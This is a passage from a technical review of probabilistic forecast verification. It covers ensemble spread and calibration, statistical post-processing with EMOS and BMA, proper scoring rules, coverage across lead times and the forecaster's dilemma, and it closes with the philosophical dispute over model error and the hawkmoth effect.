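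Grouping forecasts with similar spreads and comparing each group's root-mean-square error with its spread is more informative, but even this can miss a fault. In one of Dirkson and Buehner's simulations, a fifty-member ensemble exaggerates departures from normal. Its members have a long-run standard deviation of 2, compared with 1 for the outcomes. Its average spread nevertheless matches its error, and its rank histogram is flat. The 90% intervals extend about 1.4 units on either side of the ensemble mean. They contain nearly every outcome when that mean is within about 3 units of normal, but almost none in the remaining tenth of cases, when the forecasts are most extreme.

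Dirkson and Buehner found the same pattern in five-day summer temperature forecasts from Canada's operational ensemble for part of the southeastern United States. The members varied too much over the season, but the standard test, adjusted for bias, showed no problem.

A forecaster who trusts the test can also apply the wrong remedy. In another of their simulations, the members again vary twice as much as the outcomes, but the spread is smaller than the error. Forecasters would usually respond by adding random noise to every member, but the correct remedy is to halve each member's departure from normal, which makes the spread even smaller.

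| Ensemble | Spread | Root-mean-square error of ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| After adding noise | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| After halving the departures | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Spread and error match after either change, but with the noise the intervals are as wide as those of climatology, and more than three times as wide as necessary. Forecasters can detect this by checking whether the members have the same long-run variance as the outcomes.

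### How the early ensembles fell short

Buizza and colleagues tested ten-member versions of the three ensembles on ten-day forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height in the northern mid-latitudes. The Canadian and American ensembles started with too much spread, had about the right amount around days two and three, and had too little after that. ECMWF's starting spread was about half that of the others. It grew faster than the error for the first two days, as expected from singular vectors, then more slowly. The intervals from all three ensembles therefore widened too slowly over most of the forecast.

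The average spread of ECMWF's ensemble looked adequate on day one, but too many outcomes fell outside the range of its members. Buizza and colleagues explain that too much spread in some regions made up for too little in others. These errors cancel in the hemispheric average, but outcomes still fall outside the range too often in the regions with too little spread. The two tests disagreed again at longer lead times, when ECMWF's ensemble looked best on spread but Canada's had the smallest excess of outcomes outside its range. The Canadian ensemble may have benefited from using model versions with different biases, which placed its members further apart.

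Averaging the runs in an ensemble gained about 12 hours of lead time over a single run at day six and 24 hours at day nine. In an earlier ECMWF experiment, increasing the number of runs from 8 to 32 gained about 6 hours for the ensemble mean and 12 hours for the probabilities. This fits Leith's expectation that a few runs would be enough to estimate the mean but not the uncertainty.

### Random terms in the model

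According to Shutts (2011), in *Representing model uncertainty*, the first ECMWF ensemble was based on the assumption that errors in forecasts of this length come mainly from the starting state. All its members used the same model, so their spread left out most of the effect of model error. The American ensemble had the same gap, and NCEP compensated crudely by making the initial perturbations somewhat larger than the estimated analysis error. This slightly harmed the first days of the forecast and helped the later ones. Canada used several versions of the model and also multiplied its random observation errors by 1.8 for a similar reason.

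In October 1998 ECMWF began adding randomness while the model ran. A weather model cannot represent individual clouds or small eddies, so it uses approximate formulas, called parametrisations, for their combined effect on the larger flow. ECMWF multiplied the rates of change from these formulas by random numbers. For each ensemble member, it drew one number for each box of ten degrees latitude by ten degrees longitude and kept it for six hours before drawing another. If it had drawn a new number at every grid point and time step, the effects would largely have averaged out.

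This increased the spread at day seven by only about 6%. In the 2002 comparison, the spread of ECMWF's ensemble grew faster than that of the other two, though still more slowly than its error. Buizza and colleagues attribute part of the growth in spread to the random terms. *Stochastic representations of model uncertainties at ECMWF* describes major revisions in 2009 and 2010, which changed the distribution of the random numbers.

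Buizza and colleagues were unsure how much adding random terms to a forecast model achieves. The terms might identify the days on which the model is most likely to fail. Or they might only widen the ensemble by a suitable amount on average, which a statistical correction could do with much less computation.

### Correcting the ensemble afterwards

Two groups with overlapping members published such corrections in 2005. Tilmann Gneiting, Adrian Raftery and colleagues proposed ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution:

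y ~ N(a + b₁x₁ + … + b_M x_M, c + dS²)

Here y is the outcome, the x's are the members and S² is the ensemble variance. The forecaster chooses the constants that give the best average proper score over recent forecasts and outcomes. A proper score rewards both calibration and sharpness. The a and b terms correct the centre of the forecast, as Leith's regression did, and the c and d terms correct its width.

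Suppose the raw spread is 1 degree on settled days and 2 degrees on unsettled ones, and the corrected mean has root-mean-square errors of 2 and 2.5 degrees. Fitting the variances gives c = 3.25 and d = 0.75. EMOS then makes the intervals 25% wider on unsettled days, whereas the raw ensemble would make them twice as wide. If the spread contained no information about the day's error, d would be zero and every interval would have the same width.

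Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues proposed Bayesian model averaging (BMA), which surrounds each member with its own distribution:

p(y) = w₁g₁(y) + … + w_M g_M(y)

For temperature, each g is a normal curve centred on a bias-corrected member, and its weight w reflects how well that member has recently performed. The forecast variance is the weighted variance of the corrected members plus the variance within each curve, and this second term supplies the spread that the ensemble lacks. The BMA forecast can have two peaks if the members fall into two groups, whereas EMOS in this form always gives one.

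Both groups tested their methods on two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, and the resulting forecasts were much better calibrated than the raw ensemble. For temperature, the 90% intervals from BMA were on average 66% shorter than those from climatology.

The forecaster needs separate constants for each lead time because the ensemble's shortfall in spread changes as the forecast proceeds. At very long lead times, the b terms in EMOS should approach zero and the variance should level off at that of climatology. In their original form, these methods treat one quantity at one place at a time. Hamill's 2001 paper includes ensembles with the right variance at every place but the wrong correlations between places. Their histograms are flat at each place but may not be flat for a combination of places, such as the average temperature over a region.

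### ECMWF's ensemble today

ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has recently had too much spread in surface winds. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, which describes the successor to the November 2024 model version, lists this among the faults the upgrade addresses. The model's random terms contributed to the excess spread, and ECMWF reduced it by narrowing the range of the random numbers that alter the exchange of momentum between the air and the surface. The early ensembles had too little spread at longer lead times, and adding randomness was a remedy, but the right amount for one variable can be too much for another. Forecasters therefore have to compare spread with error separately for each variable, region and lead time.

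## 1998 to 2014: scoring intervals and distributions across lead times

Comparing spread with error can show that an ensemble is too narrow or too wide, but it can't show which of two calibrated forecasts is more useful. The tests that meteorologists, economists and statisticians now share took shape between 1998 and 2014, mostly from older ideas.

### Where outcomes fall within the forecast

In 1998 the economist Francis Diebold and colleagues proposed checking forecasts with the probability integral transform (PIT), as the statistician Philip Dawid had in 1984. It is the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome falls:

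p = F(y)

For each forecast, p = F(y), where y is the outcome and F(z) is the stated probability of an outcome of z or less. If the forecasts are calibrated, the histogram of p, which is the continuous version of the rank histogram, is flat. A 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile contains the outcome when p lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so the share of p values in that range is the interval's coverage. The histogram gives the coverage of other percentile intervals in the same way.

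In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal and climatological forecasters both passed this test. Two other forecasters also had nearly flat histograms. One, called "unfocused", knows the correct distribution but mixes it in equal parts with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. The other, following Hamill, mixes biased forecasts with ones that are too wide.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
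|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |

Gneiting and colleagues proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration, a principle that ranks the ideal forecaster first. They conjectured that no forecaster who is calibrated in a strong enough sense can be sharper than the ideal forecaster. A flat PIT histogram isn't a strong enough condition, because they also constructed forecasts that have exactly flat PIT histograms and are narrower on average than the true distributions. The last two columns of the table show proper scores, where lower is better.

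### Scores that favour honest forecasts

A scoring rule S(F, y) assigns a penalty to forecast F when the outcome is y. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the distribution is G minimizes the expected penalty by stating G, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general theory to McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery extended the theory and described the scores below in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005).

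The logarithmic score uses the forecast's probability density f at the outcome:

LogS = −ln f(y)

If the outcome has density g, forecasting f instead of g raises the expected score by ∫ g ln(g/f) dz. This is never negative, because ln x is never more than x − 1, and it is zero only when f and g are the same. The score is infinite when an outcome occurs that the forecaster had called impossible. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), one set of solar flare forecasts has an infinite average score for this reason.

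The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Matheson and Winkler described in 1976, compares the whole cumulative distribution with the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

The term 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise, so each z poses a yes-or-no question. If the forecast probability of "yes" is p and the true probability is q, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is smallest at p = q. Since this holds for every z, forecasting F instead of the true distribution G raises the expected CRPS by ∫ (F − G)² dz, so the score is proper.

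The CRPS has the same units as the outcome. For an ensemble it equals the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two randomly drawn members. For a single predicted value it is just the absolute error. For a Gaussian forecast with mean m and standard deviation σ, it is

CRPS = σ[x(2Φ(x) − 1) + 2φ(x) − 1/√π], where x = (y − m)/σ

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

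Seasonal forecasters often give probabilities for three categories: below normal, near normal and above normal. They use the ranked probability score (RPS), which Edward Epstein introduced in 1969:

RPS = Σₖ (Pₖ − Oₖ)²

Pₖ is the stated probability of category k or a lower one, and Oₖ is 1 if the outcome fell there and 0 if it didn't. The score is proper for the same reason as the CRPS. The ranked probability skill score compares its average with that of climatology:

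RPSS = 1 − RPS/RPS(climatology)

Suppose a forecaster issues reliable probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for the three categories in half of all seasons, and the same probabilities in reverse order in the other half. The ranked probability score averages 14/36, compared with 16/36 for always giving each category one third, so the skill is 12.5%. A small skill score can therefore represent a noticeable shift in the odds.

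Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for yes-or-no forecasts, the benefit of misstating one's belief becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

Robert Winkler's interval score, from 1972, needs only the two ends of an interval, l and u. For an interval that should cover a share 1 − α of outcomes, it is

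IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

With 90% intervals, α is 0.1 and each unit outside the interval adds 20 to the score. A temperature forecast of 15 to 25 degrees scores 10 if the outcome is inside. If the outcome is 27 degrees, the score is 10 + 20 × 2 = 50.

Raising the upper end u by a tiny amount ε shows why the score is proper. The wider interval adds ε to the score, but the penalty falls by 20ε whenever the outcome lies above u. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding u, so the best upper end is the 95th percentile. The same argument puts the best lower end at the 5th.

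### What the wrong width costs

Suppose the outcome is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the forecaster states a correctly centred 90% interval that extends wσ to either side. The expected interval score is

σ{2w + 40[φ(w) − w(1 − Φ(w))]}

The correct interval has w = 1.645, so its width adds 3.29σ to the score and occasional misses add 0.84σ, for a total of about 4.1σ. Halving the width reduces its contribution by 1.64σ but raises the penalty for misses to 4.62σ. Doubling the width almost eliminates misses, but the width alone then adds 6.58σ. The table compares the interval score with the other two scores for a Gaussian forecast whose stated standard deviation is wrong by the same factors, with σ = 1.

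| Stated width | Coverage of 90% interval | Interval score | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the correct width | 59% | 6.3 | 0.61 | 2.23 |
| Correct | 90% | 4.1 | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| Twice the correct width | 99.9% | 6.6 | 0.66 | 1.74 |

All three scores are best at the correct width, but they differ on which mistake is worse. The logarithmic score penalises the narrow forecast more, while the CRPS rises by only 8% for that forecast. Anyone who chooses between imperfect methods by CRPS alone may therefore end up with an overconfident one. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) compared many forecasting methods and found that calibration, sharpness and accuracy could favour quite different models.

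Improper scores can cause much larger errors. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure two days ahead from a five-member ensemble at the University of Washington. The error of the ensemble mean was 1.55 times the spread, so the forecasts needed widening. They centred a Gaussian on the ensemble mean, multiplied the spread by a factor r, and found the r that gave the best average score. This was 1.62 for the CRPS and 2.41 for the logarithmic score. For two scores that seem reasonable but are improper, the forecast density at the outcome and the forecast probability of being within one millibar of it, the best r was 0.05 and 0.02. Tuning the ensemble with either of these would have reduced its spread, which was already too small, by a factor of at least 20.

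### Splitting a score into calibration and information

Murphy showed in 1973 that the average squared error of yes-or-no probabilities, called the Brier score, splits into three parts. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score for a finite set of outcomes does the same:

average score = uncertainty − information + miscalibration

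Uncertainty is the score that climatology would get. Information, usually called resolution, measures how far the observed frequencies following different forecasts differ from the long-run average. Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities differ from those observed frequencies.

For example, suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster says 20% on half the days and 80% on the rest, and it rains on 30% and 70% of those days respectively. The uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The information is 0.2² = 0.04, because the frequencies are 0.2 away from the average. The miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01, because the stated probabilities are 0.1 away from the frequencies. The Brier score is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.22. Saying 30% and 70% instead would lower it to 0.21, and no relabelling of the same two forecasts could do better. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves in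 general that recalibration can remove only the miscalibration term.

Bröcker also proved that if one forecast can be imitated by adding noise to a second, it cannot contain more information than the second. An ideal forecaster on Tuesday knows everything that was known on Monday, so their Tuesday forecast for Friday contains at least as much information as their Monday forecast. As lead time grows, an ideal forecaster's average score should therefore rise towards that of climatology entirely through loss of information, while miscalibration stays at zero.

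Real forecasts are harder to split this way because their distributions almost never repeat, so each has only one outcome to compare it with. In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) address this by assuming that higher forecasts tend to precede higher outcomes. They applied the method to rainfall forecasts for Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich, one to five days ahead. The CRPS got worse with lead time because the forecasts became less informative. ECMWF's raw ensemble was very informative but poorly calibrated, and statistical correction improved its score considerably.

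### Coverage at each lead time and from each start

Pooling over lead times can hide large differences in coverage, as the earlier example for 500-hectopascal heights shows. The correct 90% interval around the ensemble mean widens from about ±12 metres on day 2 to ±81 metres on day 10. Suppose a forecaster pools the errors from days 1 to 10 and uses ±47 metres throughout. Overall coverage is 90%, but it is practically 100% on the first four days, 80% on day 8 and 66% on day 10. The interval score, averaged over the ten days, is 38% worse for this constant interval than for the correct ones.

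Pooling different kinds of cases can also hide poor coverage in some of them. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a general forecasting model from Google, on 36 combinations of simulated process and record length. Its 80% intervals covered about 81% of outcomes on average, but coverage in individual combinations ranged from 58% to 92%.

Forecasters should therefore also check coverage for groups of similar starting states. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) does this for birth rates as the horizon lengthens. For populations that start with moderately low fertility, one model's 80% intervals cover only about 63% of outcomes in the last five years of the forecast. All the models come close to 80% coverage at long horizons for populations that start at or above replacement level.

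Checking coverage by starting state also reveals a flaw in aiming for the narrowest intervals with the right coverage. Gneiting and Raftery compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 steps of a simulated process whose next value is much more uncertain from some states than from others.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true distribution for each state | 95.0% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
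| The same interval for every state | 95.1% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average with 95% coverage | 95.0% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The intervals in the last row are narrow because they shrink to a single point, and miss, when the next value is most uncertain. Slightly wider intervals elsewhere make up for the lost coverage, since adding coverage there takes little extra width. The interval score penalises this because the misses are large.

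### Covering a whole path

Some users need the whole path to stay inside the intervals. A reservoir manager, for instance, may have to keep the water level within limits every day for ten days. Ten calibrated 90% intervals contain the whole path 90% of the time if they always succeed or fail together, as they do in the doubling map before saturation. If successes at different lead times are independent, the figure is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Weather usually falls between the two, because a forecast that is wrong on day 6 tends to be wrong on day 7 as well. (In theory the figure could be even lower, if a miss on one day made misses on the others less likely.)

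If errors are independent from day to day, each day's interval must cover about 99% of outcomes for the whole band to contain 90% of paths. A Gaussian interval with that coverage is 56% wider than a 90% interval. The resulting band is too wide if errors on different days are strongly correlated. A forecaster with a large, reliable ensemble can instead widen the band until it contains 90% of the members' complete paths.

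### How many forecasts are enough

If n forecasts are independent, the standard error of their coverage c is

√(c(1 − c)/n)

A centre that issues a 30-day forecast every day for ten years produces about 3,650 forecasts. At 90% coverage, the formula for independent forecasts gives a standard error of half a percentage point. This is far too small, because forecasts issued on successive days share 29 of their 30 days. Only about 120 of the forecasts cover separate periods, and with n = 120 the standard error is 2.7 points, so a calibrated method could show coverage of 85% or 95% by chance. Reducing the standard error to one point would require 900 separate periods, or 74 years of forecasts.

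Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe a less crude correction, which applies to any average score. For ideal forecasts k steps ahead, errors can be related only if the forecasts were issued fewer than k steps apart. Anyone issuing a forecast today already knows the results of those that have run their course, so an ideal forecaster has used whatever they reveal. The variance of the average is then the usual variance multiplied by

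1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ₋₁)

where ρⱼ is the correlation between results j steps apart. If the correlation falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 30 days, this factor is exactly 30, which gives the same 120 or so cases. Weather has a shorter memory than that, so the true number may be higher. But forecasts with real faults can go wrong for a whole season, which lowers it.

Testing intervals at many locations provides fewer independent cases than there are locations. Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, tested 90% intervals for surface temperature in 2,048 grid cells covering the globe. Average coverage was close to 90% when each cell had its own interval width. But the daily share of cells covered had 3 to 10 times the variance it would have had if the cells were independent. After allowing for the smaller area of cells near the poles,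 the 2,048 cells were equivalent to roughly 170 to 550 independent cells. Misses also clustered in time, so Mariya estimated the sampling error by resampling blocks of 30 consecutive days.

*Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) reports coverage from only the 14 days of a single forecast. Its 95% intervals contained between 11 and 13 of the 14 outcomes, depending on the age group. The paper's caution about this result is justified, since one bad start could account for all the misses in a group.

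If two methods are scored on the same forecasts, comparing them takes fewer cases than measuring either one's coverage, because difficult weather usually worsens both scores. In 1995 Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed dividing the average difference in score by its standard error, corrected for overlap between forecast periods.

### Averaging scores over lead times

Errors are much larger at long lead times, so an average of raw scores mostly reflects the longest forecasts. In the 500-hectopascal example, the correct 90% interval has an expected score of 31 metres on day 2 and 292 metres on day 15. Halving the interval's width on day 2, a serious mistake, adds 16 metres to the expected score, the same amount as a 5.5% increase in the day 15 score.

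Converting to skill doesn't fix this, because climatology has the same score at every lead time. The logarithmic score, by contrast, penalizes the mistake equally at every lead time: halving a Gaussian's width adds 0.81 to the score on both day 2 and day 15. It is safer to report each lead time separately. *conformalForecast* (2026) gives an example in which the method with the narrowest intervals at the shortest horizon has the widest at the longest, which a pooled average would not show.

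Skill scores help compare forecasts from different places or seasons. Raw errors are smaller where the weather varies less, so a good score may only mean that the location is easy to forecast. Dividing the forecast's score by that of climatology for the same place and date removes much of this advantage.

For calibrated Gaussian forecasts with standard deviation σ, the CRPS and the interval score are both proportional to σ, so skill is 1 − σ/s, where s is the climatological standard deviation. In the example, skill falls from 90% on day 2 to 36% on day 10 and 9% on day 15.

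Intervals can keep the correct coverage even when the forecast is no better than climatology, the long-run record. The typical error of Mariya's small neural network was about the same as climatology's at five days (2.44 degrees against 2.45) and 9% larger at ten. Its intervals still had close to 90% coverage because Mariya had set their widths from the network's own past errors. On the same test, ECMWF's main forecast was still marginally better than climatology at ten days.

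### Judging forecasts only after disasters

The public usually asks how good a forecast was only after a disaster. An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a trial over the failure to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. Lerch and colleagues use this case to introduce the "forecaster's dilemma", in which the best strategy is always to predict an extreme event because forecasts are judged only when one occurs.

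In the simulation, outcomes have a long-run mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a perfect forecaster can predict a third of the variance. An "extremist" forecaster always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only the highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Climatological | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster when all outcomes are scored, but the best when only extreme outcomes are. A perfect forecaster looks bad on extreme outcomes because they are partly due to chance. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast is centred on 0.67 on average, and its 90% interval contains the outcome only about half the time. This effect gets stronger as predictability falls, so it affects long-range forecasters most.

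Lerch and colleagues explain why any proper score stops being proper when it is multiplied by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. A forecaster then gets the best expected score by stating a density proportional to w(y)g(y) instead of the true density g(y). If only outcomes above a threshold count, w is zero everywhere else, and the best-scoring forecast gives a probability of one to exceeding the threshold. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who exaggerate aren't penalized for false alarms, because nobody evaluates a forecast when the predicted disaster doesn't happen.

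People who care mainly about extremes can put the weight inside the CRPS integral, on the thresholds z, and keep every case:

∫ w(z)[F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

Weighting the thresholds keeps the score proper, because the best answer to each yes-or-no question is still the true probability. With all the weight on thresholds above 1.64, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the climatological one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. Evaluators can also safely select cases by the forecast, for example by checking how often floods followed a stated 30% chance of flooding.

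### A scoring protocol

A fair test of uncertainty over long horizons can follow these steps:

1. Choose the lead times, the interval levels and the climatology before the outcomes are known. Real-time contests enforce this. The climatology should be specific to the place and date, since forecasters deserve no credit for knowing that January is colder than July.
2. Report coverage separately at each lead time, as *Optimization-based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025) also recommends by making correct coverage at every horizon its main objective. Give a standard error that allows for overlapping forecasts, and add whole-path coverage if users depend on the path.
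3. Repeat the check for groups of forecasts that differ in something known when they were issued, such as the season, the weather pattern or the stated width. Never group them by outcome.
4. Give a proper score at each lead time. The CRPS suits full distributions and the interval score suits intervals. The logarithmic score is a useful addition where overconfidence is dangerous.
5. Convert the score to skill over climatology, using the same dates and places for both.
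6. State the lead time at which skill reaches zero. Calibrated forecasts may only approach zero (in the example, skill is still just under 2% on day 20), so in practice this is the lead time beyond which the data can no longer distinguish skill from none. It depends on the number of forecasts as well as their quality, and needs an uncertainty range of its own.

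## 2001 to 2019: imperfect models and the dispute over what ensemble probabilities mean

A score compares a forecast with the outcome regardless of how the forecast was produced, but the theory of ensembles also rests on the assumption that the model itself could have produced the outcome. Leith's formula, the flat rank histogram and the horizon formula all depend on this assumption, which no weather model satisfies. Smith points out that when grid boxes are tens of kilometres wide, many atmospheric states, with different futures, correspond to a single model state. Allen, Kettleborough and Stainforth, in *Model error in weather and climate forecasting*, add that some imperfections are intrinsic to a model's structure, so better observations would not remove them.

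### Errors that a perfect start would not prevent

Orrell, Smith and colleagues (2001), in *Model error in weather forecasting*, tried to measure how much forecast error comes from the model. They treated ECMWF's successive analyses as the path that the model should follow. If z is a small gap between the model and that path, then at time t

z(t) ≈ L z(0) + d(t)

The first term is the starting error, stretched by the matrix L as in the calculation of singular vectors. The second term is the drift, which builds up even from a perfect start because the model's rates of change are slightly wrong all along the path. Orrell and colleagues estimated the drift by running a short forecast from each successive analysis and adding the errors as vectors. Starting errors have little time to grow in these forecasts.

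They measured errors in units based on the energy of the wind and temperature differences. In a sample from the winter of 1999 to 2000, the drift averaged 315 units over a day. Drifts on consecutive days were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine, c, of 0.081. Vectors at right angles add up like the independent steps of a random walk, so the total after n days is roughly proportional to √n:

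d = 315 √(n(1 + 2c) − 2c)

This gives 574 units after three days, and the curve closely matched the forecast errors up to that point. To match later errors, Orrell and colleagues added a second term for drift errors that chaos then amplified, doubling them every 2.5 days. The two terms were about equal after five days. The square-root rule for widening intervals, which fails in the doubling map, would therefore have worked reasonably well for the first three days of these forecasts.

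The match does not prove that model error caused the growth. Orrell and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the analyses can also produce growth that isn't exponential, even with a perfect model. Simmons and Hollingsworth partly attributed the fast early growth to such errors. The result also depends on the measure. For the 500-hectopascal height, the square-root part usually dominated for only about a day. Earlier studies had found that forecast skill sometimes depended more on the starting state than on the choice of model, but Orrell and colleagues reply that two models can agree because they have similar errors.

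### How long can any model run stay close?

Shadowing is a more direct test. A model trajectory shadows the truth for as long as it stays within a chosen distance of it, normally the size of the observational error. The forecaster may pick any starting state within that distance, including one that partly cancels the model's faults. If no starting state keeps the trajectory that close beyond a certain time, better starting states alone can't correct the forecast beyond that time.

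Orrell and colleagues derived a simple estimate of this time. Suppose the drift over some period has length d, and starting errors neither grow nor shrink much overall. The run that stays closest to the truth starts d/2 away from it, on the side opposite to the drift, and ends d/2 away on the other side. A run can therefore shadow the truth for that period only if the permitted distance is at least d/2.

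They illustrated the effect with two copies of Lorenz's 1963 equations, one with r = 28 as the truth and one with r = 28.1 as the model. They started 500 model runs within 0.01 of the true state. At time 0.04 some were still that close, but by time 0.08 none were.

For weather, they first treated a detailed version of the ECMWF model as the truth and searched for starting states from which two coarser versions could follow it for two days. The best runs they found ended 82 and 114 units away, while ECMWF's ensemble perturbations were typically about 45 units. Against the real analyses, the operational model drifted 138 units in six hours, which implies a shadowing time of about four hours if the permitted distance is 45 units. This estimate rests on the drift alone, because they did not search for runs that shadowed the real analyses.

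The four-hour shadowing time is based on a distance measured across the whole model state, whereas an interval for tomorrow's temperature in one city needs to contain only that temperature. An ensemble can have the right coverage for that temperature even if every member is wrong somewhere in the hemisphere. Shadowing times show how far the perfect-model theory applies, but forecasters still have to measure coverage separately.

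Short shadowing times undermine the usual idea of a starting error. With a perfect model, Smith's ideal ensemble is drawn from the set of states that can't be distinguished using the observations, weighted by how well each one fits the data. Judd and Smith (2004), in *Indistinguishable states II*, examined this set for imperfect models and found that even small model errors matter. If the record is long enough, there may be no model trajectory that fits the observations, and the set is then empty. Smith concludes that in that case no method of choosing the starting states is optimal. The model has no "true" starting state for the forecaster to be uncertain about, unless a long shadowing run can supply one.

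### The fish in the pond

Philosophers took up the problem in the 2010s. Frigg (2013), in *Probabilistic forecasting*, argued that if a nonlinear model has even the slightest imperfection, treating its output as probabilities for decisions can be seriously misleading, and called this "nothing short of a methodological disaster". Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, developed the argument with an imaginary pond. The number r is the density of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that each week's density follows from the last by the logistic map:

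r → 4r(1 − r)

The true rule is

r → 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) r(1 − 2r² + r³)

The two curves are hard to tell apart by eye. Over one week, the largest difference between them is 0.005, at r = 0.853, where the model predicts 0.500 and the true value is 0.495.

Frigg and colleagues started 1,024 points close to a true state, ran them under both rules, and counted how many fell in each of 32 equal bins. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight. At eight weeks, the true rule still gave an informative forecast, while the model assigned high probability to densities that would not occur and almost no probability to those that would.

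They repeated this from 2,048 random starts and measured the mismatch between the model and true distributions by relative entropy, the average of ln(model probability/true probability) under the model's distribution. Relative entropy is zero for identical distributions and could reach about 10.4 in this experiment. At eight weeks, only about a quarter of the pairs of distributions broadly agreed, and almost half had a relative entropy of 7 or more.

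Smaller mismatches were also expensive. In a second experiment, the forecaster ran a casino with odds based on the four-week forecasts, which had looked good. Nine gamblers with no more information than the casino bet a tenth of their money each round. They used simple rules, such as backing every outcome with a stated chance between 1/16 and 1/8. In 2,048 repeats with a bank of £1 million, most casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, and the last did so after 40.

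Erica Thompson had named the problem the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect, in her 2013 doctoral thesis on modelling North Atlantic storms. Frigg and colleagues consider it worse than the butterfly effect, because a forecaster can handle uncertain initial conditions by stating probabilities but has no equally good response to a wrong model. They argue that spreading probability over many models does not solve the problem, because nobody can define the class of all possible models and the true one may not be among those available.

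They tentatively suggested no longer using the model's probabilities as odds. When the casino treated every event as at least 20% likely, and so never paid more than five times the stake, it stayed in business. The implied chances of an event and its opposite can then add up to more than one, so they are no longer probabilities. Such odds limit the casino's losses but don't measure how likely an event is.

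### What structural instability implies

Frigg and colleagues used the idea of structural stability to generalize beyond the pond example. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if, after any small enough change to its equations, each original trajectory has a nearby counterpart in the changed system. Mathematicians have proved which smooth, reversible systems have this property, and Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that some systems cannot even be approximated by stable ones. Frigg and colleagues concluded that modellers should assume a nonlinear model is structurally unstable unless they can argue otherwise. They conceded that they had a plausibility argument, but no rigorous proof, that this instability leads to misleading probabilities.

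Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, treated this argument as an attack on climate modelling and questioned how widely it applied. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, examined the mathematics. A system fails to be structurally stable if a single kind of arbitrarily small change breaks the matching between trajectories. That doesn't mean most small changes do so, and it doesn't establish how quickly the two sets of trajectories separate or whether ensemble probabilities change much. The theorems also concern reversible maps, and the logistic map isn't reversible, because two different densities this week can lead to the same density next week.

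Nabergall and colleagues also object to measuring how close two models are by their largest one-step error. The definition of structural stability requires the slopes of the equations to be close as well as their values. In the pond example, the slopes differ by up to 0.08, sixteen times the largest difference in value. Nabergall and colleagues accept that model error sometimes destroys skill faster than chaos does, but want evidence for each case.

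They are right about the theorems, and the pond example supports them. Both of its rules rise from 0 to a peak of 1 at r = 1/2 and fall back to 0. If we label each week L when the density is in the lower half and R when it is in the upper half, both rules can produce every possible sequence of Ls and Rs. We can then match each trajectory of one rule with the trajectory of the other that has the same sequence. The model and the true rule are therefore equivalent in the sense that structural stability requires, but the forecast still failed.

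Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, replied that the criticisms fail. They restated the claim as a conditional: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle the model's ability to give probabilities fit for decisions. But Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, notes that people often use "hawkmoth effect" loosely, and structural error can make a model's probabilities unfit for decisions even when its dynamics are not structurally unstable.

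### A wrong doubling map

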